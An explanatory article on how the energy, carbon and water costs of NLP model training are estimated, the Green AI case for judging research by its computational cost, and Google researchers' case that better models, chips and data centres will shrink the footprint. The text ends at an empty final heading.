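# The energy and environmental cost of NLP experiments, and the Green AI case for cheaper research

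## How the energy and carbon of a training run are calculated

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, question answering and dialogue. Its leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Fitting those parameters to data takes specialised chips hours or months. The chips use electricity, the power plants that supply it emit greenhouse gases, and both power plants and data centres consume water. Much of this comes from experiments that published papers don't describe.

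*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) drew attention to the subject by comparing the estimated emissions of several language models with those of cars and passenger flights. Advocates of Green AI want the field to judge research by the resources it uses as well as its accuracy. Other researchers, many of them at Google, expect better models, chips and data centres to reduce energy use and emissions. A simpler proposal is to test code before using compute on it, so that fewer runs are wasted. All of these positions rely on estimates of energy and carbon, which come from a short formula whose inputs are easy to get wrong.

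Researchers calculate energy and carbon per training run, which is one execution of the program that fits a network's parameters to data. Before a run starts, the researcher has to choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Theory seldom gives the best values, so researchers try many. Trying every combination of three values for each of five hyperparameters takes 243 runs. Crashes and new datasets add more runs, as do ablations, which leave out one component to see what it contributed. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 jobs over 172 days in the logs of one of their own projects, a model for the grammatical analysis of sentences. The shortest job lasted three minutes, a sign that it had crashed, and the longest lasted nine days.

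### The formula

For a single run, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give the calculation in two steps:

energy (kWh) = hours × number of processors × average power per processor (W) × PUE ÷ 1,000

emissions (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh)

A training run's GPU-hours are the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the usual chip for training. Energy use depends on this product, so 1,000 chips running for twenty weeks use as much energy as 10,000 running for two. If developers publish the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps) but not the running time, outsiders can calculate GPU-hours from the FLOPs and the speed of each chip. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, and OpenAI told Patterson and colleagues that each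 of its V100 GPUs performed 24.6 trillion per second, which gives about 3.5 million GPU-hours. Using the V100's theoretical peak of 125 trillion per second instead would give a fifth of that figure.

Average power is the hardest term to determine because it depends on the chip, how heavily the program uses it, and how much of the surrounding machine is counted. Patterson and colleagues measured averages of 271 W for the P100, an older GPU, and 325 W for the V100, both including a share of the server's memory, fans, network interface and host processor. Later chips draw far more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), an account of the open language models Olmo 3, puts an H100 under heavy load at about 600 W for the GPU alone. Most researchers read power from sensors on the GPU board. External power meters can be more accurate, according to *Evaluating MFU as a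 Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), but they need dedicated instruments and do not scale easily to large clusters.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, fans, pumps and losses in power distribution. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 in the latest industry survey. Weighting sites by size lowers the average to 1.36, and new, very large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates a PUE of 1.145 in 2024 for sites that serve AI equipment, against 1.45 for American data centres as a whole. Its figures come from simulated cooling systems and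 Uptime's from operators' own reports, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, a researcher who applies the survey average of 1.52 to a run in a modern AI facility probably overstates the run's energy by about a third.

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts all the gases on one scale. It depends on the grid's mix of coal, gas, nuclear and renewable power at a given place and hour. Patterson and colleagues use 0.429 kg per kWh for the United States in 2020. Across the Google sites where they traced large training jobs, the local grid's carbon intensity ranged from 0.201 kg per kWh in North Carolina to 0.545 kg in Taiwan.

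### One model, three results

Transformer (big) is a translation model with 213 million parameters. Its developers reported training it on eight P100 GPUs for 84 hours, and two teams later estimated the energy use and carbon emissions of that run.

Strubell and colleagues measured power on a single Titan X, a different NVIDIA GPU, rather than on P100s. They ran the model for at most a day and used software tools to sample the power drawn by the GPU, the host processors and the main memory. They estimated that the eight-GPU machine drew 1,515 W. Over 84 hours, it would use 127 kWh, or 201 kWh after multiplying by a PUE of 1.58. At the American average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kWh, the run emitted 192 pounds, or 87 kg.

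Patterson and colleagues measured 296 W per P100 GPU, counting everything in the rack, including fans, power supplies and the network switch at the top. At that power and a PUE of 1.59, the same 84 hours of training use 316 kWh and produce 136 kg of emissions. The team also calculated the energy use and emissions from training the same model on eight of Google's own TPU v2 chips in the company's Iowa data centre.

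| | Strubell and colleagues, P100 | Patterson and colleagues, P100 | Patterson and colleagues, TPU v2 in Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 84 | 84 | 19.4 |
| Processors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Power per processor (W) | 189 | 296 | 229 |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.11 |
| Energy (kWh) | 201 | 316 | 40 |
| Carbon intensity of the grid (kg/kWh) | 0.433 | 0.429 | 0.478 |
| Emissions (kg CO2e) | 87 | 136 | 19 |

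The two P100 energy estimates differ by 57 percent. They assume the same hours and processors, and their PUE values differ by less than one percent, so nearly all of the gap comes from the power figures, 189 W and 296 W. Part of the difference in power arises because the lower figure covers only GPU, processor and memory. Patterson and colleagues add that the host processors and the implementation of the model also differed, and they suspect that NVIDIA's monitoring tool sampled too rarely. Neither paper separates these causes, so it is unclear how much of the 107 W difference comes from fans and switches and how much from using a Titan X in place of a P100.

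Training the same model in Iowa takes about an eighth of the energy. The TPUs finish 4.3 times sooner, draw 1.3 times less power and run in a data center whose PUE is 1.4 times lower, and these factors multiply to about eight. Emissions fall a little less than energy use does, because Iowa's grid emits more carbon per kilowatt-hour than the American average.

### Emissions before and after clean-energy purchases

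The 19 kg for Iowa is a gross figure, based on the power plants that feed the local grid. Patterson and colleagues also give a net figure of 3.2 kg, which credits Google for wind power it had bought. Google subtracts the clean energy it bought on the local grid in each hour from its consumption in that hour, so a surplus in one hour does not carry over to the next. This subtraction lowers the site's carbon intensity from 0.478 to 0.080 kg per kWh.

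This is stricter than the usual rules, which let a company offset a megawatt-hour used in Georgia in July with a certificate for a megawatt-hour of clean power generated in Montana in November. Google has matched all its electricity use this way since 2017, and on that basis Patterson and colleagues put the remaining impact of its training at zero. Such a purchase reduces emissions only if the wind farm would not have been built without the buyer's money, a condition accountants call additionality. Strubell and colleagues had raised a related doubt, that renewable supply is limited and that power spent on a neural network might otherwise have heated a home. Patterson and colleagues reply that long-term contracts such as Google's pay for new wind and solar plants, so supply grows with demand. That may well be right for a large buyer over several years, but we can infer little from it about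 a single experiment. The gross figure seems better for comparing two experiments, since a contract can change the net figure without changing the program or its electricity use.

The gross figure also depends on which carbon intensity is used. An average intensity divides a grid's total emissions by its total output. But extra demand falls mainly on the plants that can raise their output to meet it, and these often burn fossil fuel. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) cites official values for Iowa's regional grid of 428 kg per megawatt-hour on average and 806 kg for the plants outside the constant base load. Using the second value instead of the first nearly doubles a run's calculated emissions.

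### Rated power and measured power

Few outsiders can measure the power that someone else's cluster draws, so they commonly estimate energy use by multiplying GPU-hours by rated power, the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet. A whole server's rating is generally the sum of its components' maximums, though the components rarely all peak together.

A server's rated power can overstate what it draws during training. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements made at Brookhaven National Laboratory on a server with eight H100 GPUs and a rating of 10.2 kW. While training a model built on Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter language model, the server drew a median of 7.92 kW with its GPUs 93 percent busy. A stress test that pushed the GPUs and host processors to their limits together reached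 only about 8.4 kW.

Newkirk and colleagues combined these data with public benchmark runs on as many as 64 such nodes. No workload averaged more than 76 percent of the rating. They then checked the two usual shortcuts against metered energy. Using the node's rating, an upper bound, gave an average error of 37 percent. Using the GPUs' ratings alone, a lower bound because it leaves out the rest of the server, gave 27 percent. Meta used the GPU method for its Llama models, so its figures for those probably err on the low side. As a replacement, the team fitted a curve in which power rises from its idle level and then flattens out:

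node power = idle power + β × log(x) ÷ (α + log(x))

Here x is the number of FLOPs each node performs in one training step, α sets how quickly the curve flattens, and β is the additional power at saturation, 6.89 kW for language models. The error fell to about 11.5 percent on the workloads used for fitting and 5.4 percent on four others. The curve may not apply to the largest commercial runs, because all the hardware was of one generation and those runs use tens of thousands of GPUs.

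In a hypothetical case from the same study, 20,000 H100s train for 90 days in Iowa. The estimated energy use is 49 GWh with the fitted curve and 68 GWh with the node rating, an error equivalent to about 8,100 tons of CO2e.

A training run that draws less power can use more energy if it takes longer. Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier twice, each time for 200 passes over the same data. With batches of 512 images, the node drew 4.68 kW, took almost 27 hours and used 123 kWh. With batches of 4,096, it drew 6.26 kW, took just over five hours and used 30 kWh. The first run used more energy because the small batches left the GPUs busy only 36 percent of the time. The comparison does not hold final accuracy constant, but it shows that changing one hyperparameter can change the energy of a run fourfold.

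### The rest of the server, and idle hours

A GPU's sensor does not measure the power used by the host processors, memory, fans and network. PUE does not account for this power either, because it covers only power used outside the computing equipment. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues therefore multiplied measured GPU power by 1.74 and then by a PUE of 1.2. Without the factor of 1.74, their electricity estimates would have been 43 percent lower.

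The factor of 1.74 comes from the research group Epoch AI, which multiplied 1.53 for the other parts of the server by 1.14 for switches and other equipment outside it. Epoch derived both numbers from specifications for NVIDIA's GB200 systems at peak load, but Olmo 3 trained on H100s, so 1.74 is only a reasonable approximation. It is probably least accurate when the GPUs are idle. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an idle H100 draws 72.5 W, or 580 W for eight. The idle node at Brookhaven drew 1,860 W, more than three times as much. Although these were different machines, the power drawn by the fans and processors clearly does not fall in proportion to that of the GPUs.

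In some kinds of training, GPUs often sit waiting. In reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and then learns from their scores, the Olmo 3 team used some GPUs to generate text and others to update the model. The GPUs updating the model were idle about 75 percent of the time and averaged 130 to 220 W each, so a calculation based on rated power would greatly overestimate their energy use.

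The basic formula counts energy only while training is under way, but a cluster also draws power between runs. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its rated power, in line with the Brookhaven data, though some industry experts told them the share could reach 50 percent in commercial use. They also assume that training servers run at 80 percent utilisation. If a working server draws 76 percent of its rated power, idling would then account for about 6 percent of its energy use. The share may be much higher on shared clusters. *From Chips to Grids*, a European policy study by interface, puts their typical utilisation at 30 to 40 percent. At 35 percent, with the other assumptions unchanged, idling would account for a third of the energy. Few measurements exist to show which figure is typical, and there is no agreed rule for assigning idle hours to particular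 experiments.

### Manufacturing and water

Embodied emissions are those from making the hardware, spread over its working life. Morrison and colleagues use 0.013 kg of CO2e per GPU-hour, assuming a four-year life, and call this a rough approximation because GPU makers do not disclose the impact of their products. Electricity for an H100 running at 600 W causes about 0.42 kg per hour, given their overheads and a Texas grid that emits 0.332 kg per kWh, so manufacturing adds about 3 percent. Manufacturing's share grows as the electricity gets cleaner. Newkirk and colleagues cite a life-cycle study of Google's TPUs in which manufacturing and the rest of the life cycle outside operation caused 10 percent of emissions on ordinary accounting and 30 percent after clean-energy purchases were counted.

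Water needs a calculation of its own:

water (litres) = energy (kWh) × (litres per kWh on site + litres per kWh at the power plant)

The on-site term is water usage effectiveness, which operators report in two ways. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a summary of research that Amazon Web Services funded, distinguishes withdrawal (all the water a site takes in) from consumption (the part it loses, mostly through evaporation). A company's figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it measures. Evaporating water is an efficient way to cool a building, so a site can often lower its PUE by using more water.

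The Olmo 3 cluster uses closed-loop cooling, and Morrison and colleagues set its on-site water consumption at zero. Their estimate counts only the water consumed at power plants, at 1.29 litres per kWh. At that rate, the 316 kWh for Transformer (big) would consume about 400 litres. The same run in a building with evaporative cooling would consume more, but the extra amount depends on the cooling system and the climate and cannot be calculated from the energy figure alone.

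## The Green AI case for judging research by its cost

Green AI focuses on how many hours of computing researchers use, while the chip, the building and the grid determine how much carbon each hour emits. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) argued that the field rewards accuracy so heavily that researchers have little reason to use less computation. They used "Red AI" for research that seeks the best scores through massive computing power, in effect "buying" stronger results. They defined Green AI as research that produces new results without increasing computation, and ideally while reducing it.

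### Growing computation and shrinking gains

Green AI starts from a 2018 blog post in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that training a leading AI system took about 300,000 times as much computation in 2018 as in 2012. That is roughly 18 doublings in six years, or one every four months. Under Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, the increase would have been eightfold. The estimate runs from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and shogi by playing against itself. Because it tracks the most demanding systems, it is weak evidence of how much the computation used in ordinary experiments grew.

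Accuracy rose much more slowly. Schwartz and colleagues report that performance grows at best logarithmically with model size, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the size by the same factor. If a model ten times as large scores two points higher, the next two points require a model a hundred times as large as the original. They report the same pattern for the amount of training data and, with less evidence, for the number of experiments. In one of their examples, the image classifier ResNeXt used almost 35 percent more computation per image than its predecessor, ResNet, and was about half a point more accurate.

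Schwartz and colleagues accept that extra computation still brings gains, though at a falling rate, so diminishing returns alone don't show that it was wasted. They object that the field does not weigh those gains against the computation used. Leaderboards, the public rankings of systems on a shared test, typically list accuracy but not computation. A team can therefore move up the ranking by doubling its computation for half a point, but gets no credit for matching the old score with half the computation.

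To check how common the emphasis on accuracy was, "Green AI" sampled 60 papers from three conferences and noted the main contribution claimed in each. The papers came from ACL 2018, the main meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and the leading NLP conference; NeurIPS 2018, in machine learning; and CVPR 2019, in computer vision. Accuracy was a target in 90 percent of the ACL papers, 80 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 75 percent of the CVPR papers. Efficiency was a target in 10, 55 and 20 percent respectively, and a paper could count towards both. The efficiency figure is highest for NeurIPS because many of its papers prove how quickly an algorithm converges, which is a theoretical form of efficiency.

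All of these percentages are multiples of five, which is consistent with a sample of 20 papers per conference. If so, the ACL figure for efficiency represents two papers. The sample is too small for fine comparisons between conferences, but it very likely reflects a strong preference for accuracy in NLP.

### What makes a result expensive

Schwartz and colleagues summarise the cost of a research result in one line:

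Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

R is the result, E the cost of processing one example, D the number of examples in the training set, and H the number of hyperparameter experiments. The equation leaves out how many times the program passes over the data, and it assumes all experiments have the same cost, although some hyperparameters change the cost of each example.

If a model needs 0.02 seconds of GPU time per example and the dataset has 900,000 examples, one pass over the data takes 5 GPU-hours. The 243-run hyperparameter search described earlier would take 1,215 GPU-hours, so a paper that reports only the best run's GPU time accounts for 0.4 percent of the total. The number of runs, H, also multiplies the effect of every other choice. Doubling the dataset adds 5 GPU-hours to a single run and 1,215 to the whole search. Code that cuts running time by 20 percent saves 1 GPU-hour on a single run and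 243 on the search.

All three factors were growing when the paper appeared. Google trained BERT-large, a 2018 language model, on 3 billion word pieces, using 64 TPU chips for four days. XLNet, a model of similar design from the following year, used ten times as much data and a training objective that required more computation. Its training took 512 chips and two and a half days, about five times as many chip-hours. H was growing too, and one Google team trained more than 12,800 networks in an automated search for better designs.

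A large H can also make results harder to interpret. Researchers at DeepMind tried 1,500 hyperparameter settings on an LSTM, an older kind of language model, and showed that it could still match the best published scores of the time. This was useful because a handful of trials had not revealed what the LSTM could do. But a fair comparison would require tuning competing models just as thoroughly, which Schwartz and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. Without it, readers can't easily tell whether a new model is better or its developers simply tried more settings. Strubell and colleagues similarly suggest that reporting tuning time could reveal when authors spent longer tuning their own model than the ones they compared it with.

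### The proposals

Schwartz and colleagues want reviewers to consider efficiency alongside accuracy, so that a paper that improves efficiency can be accepted without beating the best published score. They also want authors to publish a "price tag" for developing, training and running the model, so that later researchers have a figure to improve on. They propose measuring it in floating-point operations, though other researchers dispute that choice.

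Their third proposal is to report results across a range of budgets. Some of the same authors had earlier found that which of two models performs better can depend on how much computation the developer has available. For example, model A might score 88 percent after five hyperparameter trials and never improve, while model B scores 85 percent after five and 90 percent after a hundred. A table listing only each model's best score would favor B, but a student with time for only five trials should choose A. A curve of expected score against budget would show which model is better at each budget.

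Schwartz and colleagues call Red AI valuable and credit it with much of what the field knows. They don't call for an end to expensive research, but they object that it has been "overly dominant" and present Green AI as an option that researchers should be free to take. They even count a company's release of a trained model, itself a product of expensive research, as a green success, because other people can build on the model without paying to train it again.

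### Two separate reasons

"Green AI" gives two reasons for caring about how much computation research uses. The first is environmental, since more computation generally means more electricity and more carbon. The second is access. Schwartz and colleagues want "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write papers good enough for the leading conferences, and they mention researchers in emerging economies in particular. The two reasons are easy to conflate because they often support the same measures.

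Strubell and colleagues make the access argument in more detail. Most of the models they studied were developed outside universities. They argue that researchers with good ideas but little computing power have to work on different problems. Funding goes disproportionately to groups that already have it, and groups that cannot afford their own machines have to rent from cloud companies. They propose that funding agencies such as the US National Science Foundation pay for shared academic computing centres.

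Strubell and colleagues support this with the costs of their own sentence-analysis project, which kept about 58 GPUs busy for 172 days. Servers with that many GPUs would have cost around $145,000, and the electricity about $9,900. Renting the same computation from Google would have cost up to $350,000 for machines available on demand, but about $103,000 for machines that Google could reclaim at any moment, which is less than the price of the servers. Buying is therefore clearly cheaper only if other projects use the servers afterwards, as they expect would happen at a shared centre. Their estimate also leaves out the cost of staff and space.

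If all electricity were clean, running the machines would emit no carbon. Most of the environmental argument would disappear, leaving only manufacturing emissions and water use. The access argument would hardly change, because electricity for the project cost between 3 and 10 percent of what renting the computers would have cost. Even with free, clean power, a poorly funded group would face nearly the same bill.

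Widening access and cutting emissions can also conflict. A new academic computing centre widens access but probably raises total energy use, so someone who cares mainly about emissions would rather see experiments that need fewer machines. Participants noticed this tension at a 2022 seminar in Germany on the costs of NLP. The seminar's record, *Efficient and Equitable Natural Language Processing in the Age of Deep Learning*, by Dodge, Gurevych and colleagues, includes a note of concern about carbon emissions "in contrast to the desire for more GPUs".

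In July 2021, an ACL working group surveyed NLP researchers to find out how widely they shared these concerns. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 312 people. About 56 percent were moderately or very concerned about the field's environmental footprint. About 11 percent were not concerned at all, and most of those who explained why thought NLP research had a negligible effect compared with causes such as cars and air travel. That objection applies only to the environmental reason for judging research by its cost.

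In the previous year, a lack of computing power had kept 57 percent of respondents from running an experiment important to one of their projects. Of the 229 people who stated how many GPUs they could use, 62 percent had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, together accounting for 86 percent of all the GPUs in the survey.

The survey only partly supports the idea that those fifteen worked for large companies and everyone else for universities. Researchers in large companies reported more GPUs, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant in pairwise tests, and a few extreme cases in several groups accounted for most of the inequality. Students had significantly more trouble reproducing earlier results than researchers in large companies did. The respondents were volunteers, and none of them was in Africa, so the percentages may not be accurate for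 the field as a whole.

### The objection from scale

Much of the progress in language processing came from larger models, more data and more computation. If researchers had cut back on these in 2019, they might have learned less. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued more generally in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

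The objection has grown stronger since 2019. The largest language models that Schwartz and colleagues discussed had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) put DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly available model, at about 50 billion active parameters (those used to process each piece of text), more than thirty times as many. They describe its test scores as similar to those of the best proprietary models in early 2026.

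Colin Raffel, then at the University of North Carolina, answered Sutton at the 2022 seminar with a talk called "The Sweet Lesson". Raffel accepted that computation wins in the long run, but argued that at any given time a cleverer and more efficient method can often beat a larger one, and that the search for efficiency has often produced methods that scale better. At the same meeting, Jonathan Frankle reported that in only four months the company MosaicML had made standard language models train twice as fast, and standard vision models seven times as fast, by changing the training algorithm. These speedups are good evidence that a lot of the computation in ordinary training was unnecessary, but weaker evidence against the need for scale, since a laboratory can apply the same improvements to a larger model.

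The objection seems decisive against a rule that would block expensive research, which Schwartz and colleagues do not propose, but it has little force against reporting how much computation research uses. Supporters of scale need those figures too, because they cannot show what additional computation achieves without them.

A peer reviewer may have to choose between a paper with the best score and one that comes close with much less computation, and *Green AI* gives no rule for weighing accuracy against computation. *Efficient Methods for Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, defines a more efficient system as one that produces the same output with fewer resources. That definition is enough to choose between systems that perform equally well, but when the one that uses fewer resources performs slightly worse, reviewers still have to use their judgement.

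### What changed in NLP

The first organised response was the SustaiNLP workshop, which began in 2020 and included a shared task on running models efficiently. Moosavi, Gurevych and colleagues edited the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Simple and Efficient Natural Language Processing* (2021).

The ACL's executive committee meanwhile appointed the working group behind the survey. The group included Strubell and three of the four people who wrote *Green AI*. In *Efficient NLP policy document*, a notice inviting comments on their draft, Arase, Blunsom and colleagues (2021) gave both reasons for acting: the growth in computation excluded large parts of the community from work on the best models and used increasing amounts of energy. The committee approved the policy on 2 April 2022.

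According to the notes in Dodge and colleagues' seminar record, the policy recommended that conferences give authors and reviewers instructions on the subject, add a question about it to the review form, have a permanent track for papers on efficiency, and award badges to papers that come with code and data. The notes also list a weakness: the chairs of each conference could choose to ignore the policy. Under ACL's *Conference Handbook*, organisers now have to follow it.

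In the survey, about 90 percent of respondents said they would consider submitting to such a track, although the question addressed people who already had suitable work. Most respondents (84 percent) also supported making reviewers justify requests for additional experiments. About 30 percent had received requests they could not afford, and most of that group thought the criticism unfair. Only 41 percent wanted authors to justify how they had spent their own computing budget. Researchers were evidently more interested in limiting other people's demands than in accounting for their own use, which may be a problem for the price tag.

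EMNLP, another large NLP conference, introduced an efficiency track in 2022. Its *Call for Main Conference Papers* for 2026 still lists "Efficient Methods for NLP" as a topic, and ACL's *Main Conference* page for the same year includes "LLM Efficiency". ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service that the ACL's conferences share, has a standing area for efficient methods and also lets authors mark any paper as a contribution for settings with little computing power. That label concerns access to computing, and none of the listed contribution types covers energy or emissions.

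Schwartz and colleagues wanted efficiency to count in judging every paper, but a track makes it a specialty. ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR*, a 2024 guide for authors, describes the area with terms such as quantization (storing parameters at lower precision), pruning (removing some of them), distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and data-efficient training. These reduce E and D in the equation, but no keyword refers to H, the number of experiments. *Green AI* had criticized earlier work on efficiency on much the same grounds, because most of it reduced only the computation needed to process a single example.

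The instructions to reviewers come closer to the original proposal, because they apply to all papers. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that beating the best published score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution, and it names efficiency as another kind of improvement. Reviewers who think a paper's claim depends on an additional experiment must explain why, and any other experiment they propose counts as a suggestion. This rule could reduce H directly, but only for experiments that reviewers would otherwise have demanded.

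### The case in 2026

McGinness and colleagues want to go further and require every paper to state how much carbon dioxide its experiments emitted. They expect this to change researchers' behaviour, much as keeping a food diary may improve a person's diet. They used an AI model to read the 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025 and found that about 40 percent reported in some form how much computation they used, while about 1 percent mentioned sustainability or environmental impact. Researchers who disclose their computation apparently do so for reasons other than its environmental impact.

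They also propose an alternative to the pursuit of the best score, the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job". It supplies the exchange rate that *Green AI* lacked. A model is acceptable if its accuracy, A, falls short of the best model's by no more than their combined uncertainty:

A(best) − A ≤ √(Δ(best)² + Δ²)

Here Δ is the uncertainty in each model's accuracy. The researcher then picks the cheapest acceptable model. Suppose the best model scores 91 percent and a smaller one 89.5 percent, each with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. The permitted gap is 2.1 points, so the smaller model qualifies. McGinness and colleagues followed this principle in their own study, where they tried eight language models on 200 papers, found no statistically significant difference among the strongest five, and used the smallest of those to read the remaining papers.

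Awkwardly, the rule favours cheap models when the test is imprecise. If a larger set of test questions reduced each uncertainty in the example to 0.5 points, the permitted gap would shrink to 0.7 points and the smaller model would fail. The rule also applies to existing models, and its cost term covers using them but not the hyperparameter searches and failed runs that went into building them.

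## The case that better models, chips and data centres will shrink the footprint

Green AI depends on reviewers, conferences and funders changing what they reward. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), a group at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, expect more of the savings to come from technology. They support much of the Green AI programme, including reporting energy use and counting efficiency when judging papers. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, they predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade, provided that everyone who trains models adopted four practices. The forecast covers all of machine learning, the wider field of programs that learn from data, but its two main examples are language models.

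### The four practices

The practices are choosing an efficient model, a chip suited to machine learning, an efficient data centre and a place with clean electricity. The table gives the typical saving from each and the saving in the group's main example. That example moves from a Transformer model trained on P100 GPUs in an average data centre in 2017 to Primer, a newer model of equal quality, trained on Google's TPU v4 chips in 2021.

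| Practice | Typical reduction | Reduction in the example | Cumulative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 to 10 times | 4.2 times | 4.2 times |
| Chip | 2 to 5 times | 13.7 times | 57 times |
| Data centre | 1.4 to 2 times | 1.4 times | 83 times |
| Location (carbon only) | 5 to 10 times | 9 times | 747 times |

Multiplying the savings at the top of the typical ranges gives 100 times less energy and 1,000 times less carbon, the group's headline figures. Multiplying those at the bottom gives 14 times less energy and 70 times less carbon. In *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, a summary for general readers, Patterson (2022) gives the model range as 3 to 10 times, which fits the example better.

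The result depends heavily on the starting point. NVIDIA optimised the P100 for graphics, so replacing it brings an unusually large gain. A researcher who rents modern GPUs from a cloud company already has most of the savings from better chips and data centres, but a better model could cut their energy use to perhaps a quarter.

One way to make a model efficient is to make it sparse, which means splitting parts of the network into blocks called experts and using only a few of them for each piece of text. The model can then have more parameters without a matching rise in computation. Another way is to let a program search for better designs. One such search at Google used 7.5 MWh and found the Evolved Transformer, which matches Transformer (big) on translation with 25 percent less energy. Google then used the design for a chatbot called Meena. Patterson and colleagues estimate that this saved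 48.5 tons of CO2e in one training run, about 15 times the emissions of the search. Strubell and colleagues, who did not have access to Google's records, had estimated the search's emissions at 88 times the actual figure.

Cloud companies have a commercial reason to adopt efficient chips. Across four generations of TPU, a chip's power was almost perfectly correlated with the total cost of owning it, so a company looking for the cheapest computation also saves energy. Efficient buildings save money too. Cloud companies also tend to keep their servers busier than other owners do, which the factor of 1.4 for data centres leaves out because it covers only the lower PUE.

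The effect of location surprised Patterson and colleagues most. In 2020 the carbon-free share of electricity at Google's American sites ranged from 19 percent in Nevada to 93 percent in Iowa. Training can move to the cleaner sites because it does not have to run near users, as a service for them does. Some early reviewers objected that each job sent to a clean data centre would push another into a dirtier one. The group replied that data centres are often partly idle, that cloud companies buy land with room for more buildings, and that Google's large models train on machines that do no other work.

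Part of the ninefold cut attributed to location probably comes from Google's energy contracts. The 2022 paper labels its emissions gross, but it uses hourly accounting that credits Google for wind power it has bought.

Only some of these gains can continue. A data centre with a PUE of 1.1 can cut its energy use by at most another 9 percent, and moving a run that already uses nearly clean power would reduce its emissions only slightly. Better models and chips brought a 57-fold saving in four years, or about 2.7 times a year. Green AI starts from an estimate that the computation behind leading systems grew about eightfold a year until 2018. If both rates had continued, the largest runs would have used more energy each year despite the improvements.

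The group's second example compares OpenAI's GPT-3 with GLaM, a more accurate model that Google trained 18 months later. Training GPT-3 took 10,000 V100 GPUs almost 15 days, used 1,287 MWh and caused 552 tons of emissions, about as much as three round trips of a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. GLaM has seven times as many parameters but activates at most 8 percent of them at once. Training it used 2.8 times less energy, about 460 MWh, and emitted about 14 times less carbon. Most of the difference in carbon comes from cleaner electricity, which emitted 0.088 kg per kWh in Oklahoma for GLaM, compared with an assumed American average of 0.429 for GPT-3. If Google had stopped training GLaM as soon as it matched GPT-3, it would have used half as much energy.

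### Training compared with use

Patterson and colleagues also published the first figures from a large cloud company for the share of its energy that goes to machine learning. For one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, they added up the energy used by Google's TPUs and GPUs, including their servers and network equipment, and estimated how much energy ordinary processors used when running models. Machine learning took 10 to 15 percent of the company's energy in each of those weeks, although it accounted for 70 to 80 percent of the floating-point operations. This is partly because fetching a number from memory can take thousands of times as much energy as an arithmetic operation.

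About three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning went to inference, which means running finished models for users, and two-fifths went to training. The slides *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning* (Patterson, 2022) give these shares as less than 9 percent and less than 6 percent of Google's total energy use. The figures cover research and development as well as products. Google used 15.4 TWh in 2020, so if the April shares held all year, training took between 0.6 and 0.9 TWh, which is 480 to 720 times the energy used in training GPT-3.

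Other companies reported an even larger share for inference: NVIDIA put it at 80 to 90 percent of the machine learning workload, and Amazon Web Services at 90 percent of demand in its cloud. Patterson and colleagues therefore warn against minimising training energy alone. If a model uses 10 units of energy in training and 90 in use, a new version that takes twice as much energy to train but 20 percent less to run uses 20 plus 72, or 92 units instead of 100. This reasoning applies to models with many users. Most experimental models never have any, so savings in later use cannot offset the energy used to train them.

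The group took the stable share as strong evidence that energy use was under control. But Google's total energy use had risen from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, so if machine learning's share stayed the same, its energy use grew by 26 percent in a year. Better technology had kept machine learning's energy use from growing faster than that of Google's other work, but both were still growing.

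The history of data centres supported the forecast better. Between 2010 and 2018 their computing capacity worldwide rose by 550 percent but their energy use rose by only 6 percent, so the energy for each unit of computing fell to about a sixth. Forecasters in 2010 had expected energy use to rise by 70 percent. Patterson's slides also quote a calculation from January 2022 that, on the existing trend, training the largest model in 2026 would cost more than the American GDP. That trend did not continue. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, which is about 0.2 percent of the $20 trillion in the calculation.

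### Training runs after the forecast

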